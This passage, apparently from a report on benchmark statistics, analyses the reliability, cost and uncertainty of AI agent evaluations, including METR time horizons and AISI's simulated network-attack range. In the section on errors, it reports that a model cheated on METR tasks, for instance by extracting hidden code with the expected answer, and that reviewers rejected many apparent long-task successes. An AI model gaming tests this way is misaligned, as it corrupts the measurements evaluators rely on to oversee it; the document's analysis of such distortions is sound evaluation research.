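Someone who buys a finished coding agent doesn't care whether its strength comes from the model or the scaffold. For this buyer, the interaction between model and scaffold is a real difference between products. Hardy and colleagues call the combination of a model and a scaffold a system, and calculate the reliability of a ranking of systems as

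(σ²_M + σ²_A + σ²_MA) / (σ²_M + σ²_A + σ²_MA + (σ²_IM + σ²_IA + σ²_e)/n_i),

where σ²_A is the variance between scaffolds and σ²_IA the interaction between tasks and scaffolds. Every error term is now divided by the number of tasks. If σ²_A is 1 and σ²_IA is 2 in the invented example, 50 tasks give 3/(3 + 12/50), or 0.93. The same 50 tasks with one scaffold had a reliability of only 0.45 for ranking models.

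Hardy and colleagues found a similar contrast in a later, larger version of the leaderboard's data, with 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted a language model run at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
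| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench (errands on the web) | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

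The reliability for systems is at least 0.935 on every benchmark, while the reliability for models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097, which is the gain on TAU-bench Airline. USACO has the most tasks of any benchmark in the table but one of the lower reliabilities for models.

The published variances reproduce the reliability figures for models when n_a, the number of scaffolds, is 1, so those figures apply to a ranking made with one scaffold. On the weaker benchmarks, adding a second scaffold would improve reliability much more than adding tasks. On GAIA, nearly all the error comes from the interaction between models and scaffolds, so averaging over two scaffolds would raise reliability from 0.32 to about 0.48, while unlimited tasks would raise it by only 0.007.

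Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the rankings from two scaffolds would agree if the same models attempted the same tasks. Psychologists use a similar measure of agreement between two examiners. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The low estimate fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that different companies' models did best with different scaffolds on Online Mind2Web.

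A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its total score. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that, over the whole leaderboard, success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model. A company that needs an agent for one kind of job may therefore learn little from an average score, even a very reliable one.

### The same number of tasks on nine benchmarks

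A leaderboard with several benchmarks adds another source of error, because a model may be unusually good at the kind of work in one of them. Hardy and colleagues therefore fitted a second set of variances to all nine benchmarks together. With n_b benchmarks, n_i tasks in each and n_a scaffolds, the error variance for ranking models is

σ²_BM/n_b + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_BMA/(n_b·n_a) + σ²_IM/(n_b·n_i) + σ²_e/(n_b·n_i·n_a).

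Here σ²_BM is the interaction between benchmarks and models, and σ²_BMA is the interaction among benchmarks, models and scaffolds. If a tester spreads a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks, n_b·n_i stays the same, so the last two terms do not change, but the terms with n_b alone get smaller. Spreading the tasks is therefore worthwhile as long as new benchmarks are about as informative as the old ones and cost nothing extra to set up.

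Hardy and colleagues project that the reliability rises from about 0.44 to 0.75 when the same number of tasks covers nine benchmarks instead of one. Their published estimates show where the gain comes from. The variance between models is 0.61, and the interactions have variances of 0.27 (benchmark and model), 0.13 (model and scaffold), 0.30 (all three) and 0.77 (task and model). The remainder is 3.29. With one scaffold and all 1,117 of the leaderboard's tasks in a single benchmark, the reliability would be

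0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30 + 0.004) = 0.46.

Spread over nine benchmarks, it would be

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.03 + 0.13 + 0.03 + 0.004) = 0.76.

These figures use only the average estimates and ignore the uncertainty around them, so they are slightly higher than Hardy and colleagues' own projections. Tasks contribute 0.004 in both cases. With nine benchmarks, most of the remaining error is the 0.13 from the interaction between models and scaffolds, which adding more benchmarks does not reduce.

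As a check, Hardy and colleagues applied the same analysis to the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, with nine models and four scaffolds. The analysis again favoured spreading tasks over several benchmarks. The check is weak because they could use only the benchmarks with at least three tasks, and the collection's developers had chosen the tasks for difficulty and quality, not at random.

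### Signal-to-noise ratio per dollar

Running the whole leaderboard costs more than $47,000, according to Hardy and colleagues. Using the same number of tasks from each benchmark would achieve comparable reliability for about $19,000. They estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark are enough for a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5, or a reliability of about 0.71. This would cost $8,144, about 83% less than the whole leaderboard, and give a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.31 per $1,000.

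The next table extends the comparison to other numbers of tasks, using the published variances, one scaffold, and an assumed cost of $582 ($8,144 / 14) for each additional task per benchmark.

| Tasks per benchmark | Cost | Signal-to-noise ratio | Reliability | Signal-to-noise ratio per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $580 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 1.62 |
| 5 | $2,900 | 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 14 | $8,100 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
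| 33 | $19,200 | 2.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| All (33 to 307) | $47,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

The signal-to-noise ratio per dollar falls by a factor of about 25 across the rows, because most of the error does not shrink as the tester adds tasks. If all the error averaged out, the ratio would be the same in every row. The ratio therefore favours short tests, just as reliability divided by time does. By this measure, the best value is a test with one task per benchmark, whose reliability is below 0.5. Comparing designs at equal cost or equal reliability again avoids this problem.

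For example, no number of tasks is enough to reach a reliability of 0.80 with one scaffold, because the ceiling is 0.76. Two scaffolds with seven tasks per benchmark reach 0.80, compared with 0.73 for one scaffold with 14 tasks, and both designs need 126 runs per model. If runs cost the same with both scaffolds, the improvement adds no cost. However, both scaffolds would have to work on all nine benchmarks. None of the 13 on the leaderboard does, though one works on eight, so somebody would first have to build or adapt them.

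Individual benchmarks differ far more in value for money. ScienceAgentBench's reliability of 0.628 for ranking models corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.69, or 0.13 per dollar at Kapoor and colleagues' average price of $13 per agent. Online Mind2Web has a ratio of 0.17 and costs at least $450 per agent, which gives at most 0.0004 per dollar, over 300 times less. Cutting Online Mind2Web from 300 tasks to 50 would lower its reliability for ranking models only from 0.148 to about 0.13, and would save about $375 per agent if all its tasks cost the same.

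This doesn't make ScienceAgentBench a substitute for Online Mind2Web, because analysing data and using websites are different skills. Online Mind2Web also has a reliability of 0.974 for choosing a complete web-browsing system. Dollar figures also go out of date quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, and they report tokens alongside dollars.

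### How certain the projections are

The estimates for each benchmark come from only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds ran on only one benchmark each. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds on Online Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577, so two scaffolds might produce unrelated rankings or fairly similar ones.

The ceiling for the whole leaderboard is uncertain for the same reason. Hardy and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of the interaction between models and scaffolds at 0.36, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.61. If the other variances stay the same, the highest reliability that one scaffold can reach on nine benchmarks is 0.90 when this standard deviation is 0.05 and 0.58 when it is 0.61. In the first case, a second scaffold would add little. The evidence that extra tasks hardly matter at the present size is much stronger than the evidence on how much a second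 scaffold would help.

A flawed scaffold can distort the estimates too. Kapoor and colleagues found that one scaffold for TAU-bench Airline had examples from the benchmark in its instructions, so they excluded it from their results. Hardy and colleagues still list it among the three scaffolds for that benchmark, so some of the scaffold variation they measured may come from leaked answers.

The benefit of spreading tasks across benchmarks also depends on which ones the tester uses. When Hardy and colleagues removed each of the nine benchmarks in turn, leaving out CORE-Bench Hard lowered the reliability most. The signal-to-noise ratio fell below 2, the bottom of their guideline range. They traced most of CORE-Bench Hard's contribution to one scaffold that separates the models especially well.

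None of the projected reliabilities comes from a new test, but Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from the existing results. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the model ranking had an average Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, at 82% lower cost, and the same model came first in 83% of draws. The overlap with the full results inflates this agreement, as it does for other subsets, and the scaffolds were also the same.

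Hardy and colleagues provide a more independent check by comparing two rankings of the models with results from four benchmarks outside the analysis. One ranking used the models' average scores on the leaderboard, and the other used their estimated abilities after separating out the effects of tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks. Agreement with the four benchmarks (Kendall's τ) had a mean of 0.46 for the ranking by average score and 0.79 for the ranking by estimated ability. But three of the benchmarks had only six or seven models in common with the leaderboard, and the interval for the difference included zero on all four.

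### Log-odds and absolute scores

All these reliabilities are for abilities measured on a log-odds scale, where a success rate p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). This scale suits statistical models of pass-fail results, but it stretches differences between very low scores. A one-unit increase raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 2% to only about 5%. On a benchmark with 65 tasks, an agent starting at 50% would solve 15 more tasks, and one starting at 2% would solve two more.

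SciCode has 65 tasks, and every model solves fewer than 10% of them. Its reliability for ranking models with one scaffold, calculated from Hardy and colleagues' published variances, is about 0.77 on the log-odds scale but only about 0.43 on the scale of raw results. A reader who sees only the log-odds figure could easily overestimate how stable the leaderboard is.

Absolute scores are less reliable still. If a company wants to know whether a model can solve at least 30% of tasks, an easy draw of tasks or a generally better scaffold changes the answer, even though neither affects the ranking. The error variance therefore also has to include the differences between tasks, the differences between scaffolds and the interaction between the two:

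(σ²_I + σ²_IM)/n_i + (σ²_A + σ²_MA)/n_a + (σ²_IA + σ²_e)/(n_i·n_a),

where σ²_I is the variance between tasks. For SciCode, the reliability of the absolute scores is then about 0.16. Hardy and colleagues conclude that none of the nine benchmarks has enough signal for reliable absolute scores of models.

### Reliability as an agent's consistency

Engineers use "reliability" for a property of the machine instead of the test, so a reliable lift is one that works every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this sense to AI agents and divides it into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changes in wording or tools, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning limited harm when something goes wrong.

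They measure the consistency of an agent's results by running each task K times. If the agent succeeds in a share p̂ of the runs, the task scores

(2p̂ − 1)²,

and the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks. Five successes or five failures out of five give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks is therefore perfectly consistent. An agent with a 60% chance on every task has the same success rate but a true consistency of only 0.04.

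With few runs, this measure is biased upward. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0, but its expected score over K runs is 1/K, or 0.2 with five runs, because successes and failures rarely split evenly. Adding tasks does not reduce this bias. If the runs are independent, the tester can remove the bias by replacing the measured consistency C with (KC − 1)/(K − 1).

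Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models five times per task on GAIA and on 26 checked tasks from TAU-bench Airline. Over two years of model releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers used only one scaffold per benchmark and acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results.

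Highly consistent agents do not make a test reliable in the sense psychologists use. If ten agents are perfectly consistent and equally good, a test cannot rank them, and its reliability is 0. But a test with enough tasks can reliably rank very inconsistent agents if their average success rates are far apart.

Inconsistency adds to a test's error as part of σ²_e. Most combinations of task, model and scaffold on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard have only one run, so Hardy and colleagues could not tell how much of σ²_e came from luck and how much from lasting effects specific to particular combinations. Repeated runs like those of Rabanser and colleagues would separate the two and show whether rerunning the same tasks could reduce the error.

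## Tests made of very long tasks: METR's time horizons and the UK institute's network range

An average run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $1.84. One run of a very long task can cost over a thousand times as much. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a run that took 19 days and cost $2,600. At these prices, testers can afford only a few tasks and a few runs of each, so the random error is large. They can save money by stopping runs early, but this makes the score too low.

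### What a long task costs

The 19-day run comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole computer programs without seeing the original code. Epoch AI, a research organisation, developed it with METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved one MirrorCode task in 14 hours for $251. The developers believe the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

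For its leaderboard, Epoch AI uses 15 programs, each in two programming languages, and runs each of the 30 tasks three times, for a total of 90 runs. Testing one model would cost about $22,600 if every run cost $251, or $234,000 if every run cost $2,600. Each run may use up to 10 billion tokens and last up to seven days, so the test can take a week even if all the runs happen at once. The 19-day run would not have finished within that limit.

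This gives only modest precision. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks. At that rate, 30 independent tasks give a 95% margin of error of ±18 points if an agent always gets the same result on a given task. The tasks also come in pairs that share a target program, and if both tasks in a pair always had the same result, the margin would be ±25 points.

A tester comparing agents with people also has to pay the people. At an assumed $100 per hour, three experts who each spend 16 hours on a task cost $4,800, and any who fail have to be paid too. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the original study's main authors, says that creating tasks and timing people were both very expensive, so the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the study's authors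 wrote that METR's measure is easy to interpret but does not use data very efficiently.

### From human working times to a time horizon

METR expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert four hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary mean is five. Where no reliable human times exist, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking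 the task.

The agent then attempts each task six times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success p to the task's length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The number h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, the agent succeeds on one-hour tasks with 80% probability, on four-hour tasks with 50% and on 16-hour tasks with 20%.

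METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's results most likely. It groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of m a weight of 1/√m. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a family of one, rather than nine times.

METR calculates the 95% interval with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. The interval therefore accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite and in how each run turns out.

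The horizon is very sensitive to small errors in the success rate because the curves are shallow. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two horizons correspond to a β of about 0.6. If the agent's success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, a curve with the same β would nearly double its 50% horizon, to almost 24 hours.

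### Five tasks of 16 hours or more

METR's current suite has 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those. Only five tasks in the whole suite take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30.

With one run on each of the 31 long tasks, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Repeating the runs lowers this only a little, because an agent often gets the same result on a task each time. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With that split and a 50% chance of success on the mixed tasks, six runs per task would lower the standard error to 7.6 points. For the five longest tasks alone, six runs each would still leave a standard error of 19 points.

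In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is nearly twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the shape of the curve at task lengths with no results. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

More long tasks do narrow the interval, as METR found when it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5 before and after the change:

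| Suite | Tasks of 8 hours or more | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 289 | 110–1,268 |
| Enlarged | 31 | 320 | 170–729 |

The new interval is 60% as wide as the old one on a logarithmic scale, which suits a quantity that varies by factors. The square law predicts 67% if only the long tasks affect the width. Halving the new width would take about 124 long tasks.

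Whether the present intervals are too wide depends on which models are being compared. In one comparison, METR published new horizons and intervals for seven models, from two versions of GPT-4 at under four minutes to Claude Opus 4.5 at over five hours. The logarithms of these horizons have a reliability of about 0.97. Among the four models with the longest horizons (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4), the reliability is only about 0.64. The second figure somewhat understates how well the test ranks these four, because all the models attempt the same tasks and share some of the error.

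*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* accepts that the test shows the trend over several years, but argues that it cannot separate models as obviously different as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap substantially. A METR researcher largely agrees. He writes that he doesn't know whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

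METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated. METR has since evaluated newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol ran into a difficulty unrelated to the number of runs.

### Errors that more runs would not remove

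GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's *GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) gives three horizons, depending on how the analyst scores such runs:

| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5–40 |
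| Left out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| As successes | Over 270 | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Running every task a hundred more times would make each figure more precise but wouldn't show which one to use. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating runs overstates it if the model cheats mainly when it can't solve a task. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

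Cheating distorts results on the longest tasks for other models too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours. METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model could in theory take about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks because staff have to restart failed runs, repair tasks and review suspected cheating. Halving the number of runs would therefore save much less than half the time.

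Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty on β², which made all the curves slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were up to 20% too high. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12 after the correction. More runs would not have reduced this bias, because the procedure uses only the success rate on each task, and the penalty has the same weight whether that rate comes from six runs or 600.

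Other choices have similar or larger effects. METR tried several of them on Claude Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon (hours) |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12.0 |
| All runs on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 |
| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 7.2 |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 |

In the second row, removing a few failures on very easy tasks shortens the horizon, even though it improves the model's record. Those failures make the curve shallower, so without them it falls more steeply and crosses 50% earlier. In the third row, almost all of the difference comes from a few public machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well.

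The adjustment in the last row is the least certain. METR's researcher found that 80% of expert estimates lie within a factor of four of the true task length. The tasks with the longest estimates are therefore likely to be shorter than estimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. He puts the overestimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 25–40% but stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

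Putting a time limit on the human attempts can cause a bias in the opposite direction. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original study, people failed if they had not finished within eight hours. METR averages only the successful times, so if slow workers would have needed ten hours, the average leaves them out and the task looks shorter than it is. The limit also makes it impossible to measure a human time for a 16-hour task.

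### Ten attempts at one network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses far fewer exercises than METR. One of them, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network in which an agent has to complete a 32-step attack in sequence. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The test records how many steps the agent completes and whether it reaches the end.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the network range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. AISI later reported that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

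The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors works badly with only ten attempts. The Wilson interval works better because it includes every success rate p for which the observed rate p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. Its ends are

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 and n is the number of attempts.

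| Successes in 10 attempts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–28% |
| 3 | 11–60% |
| 6 | 31–83% |

The earlier version of Mythos Preview might therefore finish as few as one attempt in nine or more than half of them. The results do not establish that the later version is better at this exercise. If both versions had the same chance of success and nine attempts succeeded in total, their numbers of successes would still differ by at least three about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, this would take up to 4.2 billion tokens per version instead of one billion.

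Other evidence does suggest that the later version is stronger. The later version finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a second simulated network, which the earlier version had never completed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the later version as much stronger and the earlier one as very close to GPT-5.5.

The intervals also apply only to this network, scaffold and token limit, so even 1,000 attempts would not show how the agent performs on other networks. AISI notes that its simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results do not show whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

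### What credit for each step adds

If AISI recorded only completions, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero. AISI also counts steps, which shows differences between those models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview.

A simple model shows how much information the steps add. Assume that each of the 32 steps has the same chance of success, q, and that a run ends at the first failure. The chance of completing all the steps is then P = q³². On average a run gets as far as attempting (1 − P)/(1 − q) steps, and each attempted step works like a small pass-fail exercise with information 1/(q(1 − q)) about q. The completion result alone provides (32q³¹)²/(P(1 − P)). Dividing the information from the steps by the information from completion gives approximately

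(1 − P)² / (P · (ln P)²).

| Chance of completing all the steps | Information from steps relative to completion alone |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.02 |
| 30% | 1.13 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 21 |

Recording the steps helps about as much as running 10% more attempts when an agent finishes 30% of its attempts, and as much as running 20 times as many when it finishes one in a thousand. Partial credit is therefore most useful for tracking agents that are still far from completing the task.

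The calculation assumes equally hard steps, but real steps vary in difficulty. Under that assumption, a 30% chance of completion would imply an average of 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a 22% chance of completion, but it finished none of its ten attempts, which would happen only 9% of the time at that rate. One difficult step near the end could produce this pattern, so a tester shouldn't infer a completion rate from average steps.

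Agents with the same average can also behave very differently. An agent that always stops at step 16, and so never completes the task, has the same average as one that completes it in half its attempts and fails at the first step in the others. Reporting both the completion rate and the spread of steps helps to distinguish them.

Recording where each run ended can also prevent a wrong conclusion. Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial control systems, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to get through first. AISI therefore did not take its failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

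### Stopping runs at a token limit

Results on AISI's network depend heavily on the token limit set for each run. The average number of steps completed kept rising as models used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, and AISI expects that Mythos Preview would do better with a higher limit. A lower limit would make runs cheaper but bias the score downwards.

The tester should therefore state the limit as part of the quantity being measured. Ten runs of 100 million tokens give an unbiased estimate of the average number of steps within 100 million tokens, but a biased estimate of what the agent could achieve with a billion.

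Take a budget of one billion tokens and an agent that averages 12 steps after 10 million tokens, 19 after 50 million and 22 after 100 million. These averages for shorter runs are invented, as is a standard deviation of 8 steps between runs. The tester wants to know the average at 100 million:

| Runs | Tokens per run | Bias (steps) | Standard error (steps) | Total error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
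| 100 | 10 million | −10 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 50 million | −3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 100 million | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The ten full-length runs are best even though their standard error is three times that of the 100 short runs. The short runs would be better only if their bias were below 2.4 steps. With ten times the budget, the standard error of the full-length runs would fall to 0.8 steps, and a bias of even one step would make the short runs worse.

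Short runs may be good enough for ranking agents if the limit reduces the number of steps each agent completes by about the same amount. But an agent that improves late loses more steps than one that makes quick progress and then gets stuck, so the ranking can change, as it did in Legg and Veness's short episodes.

A full-length run also contains the result of every shorter run, provided that the agent does not behave differently when told the limit. For example, a tester can check how many steps the agent had completed after 10 million tokens without running the test again, but cannot use a run that stopped there to find out how many steps the agent would have completed with more tokens.

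AISI mixed shorter and longer runs for some older models. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and five up to 100 million. If the five long runs are among the 15, the total is at most 600 million tokens, compared with 1.5 billion for 15 full-length runs. The average beyond 10 million tokens is less precise because it depends on only five runs.

The ten short runs can still improve the full-length average. If the five long runs happened to be ahead of the other ten after 10 million tokens, their final average is probably too high, and the tester can adjust it downwards, much as poker researchers correct for good cards. With a correlation r between the steps at 10 million and at 100 million tokens, the best adjustment gives a variance of

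σ² · ((1 − r²)/5 + r²/15),

where σ is the standard deviation between full-length runs. If r is 0.8, the five long and ten short runs are as precise as 8.7 full-length runs, which would use up to 870 million tokens. The actual gain would be smaller because a tester can't estimate r well from five runs. If r is 0.3, the mixture is worth only 5.3 full-length runs, and spending the same 600 million tokens on six full-length runs would be better.
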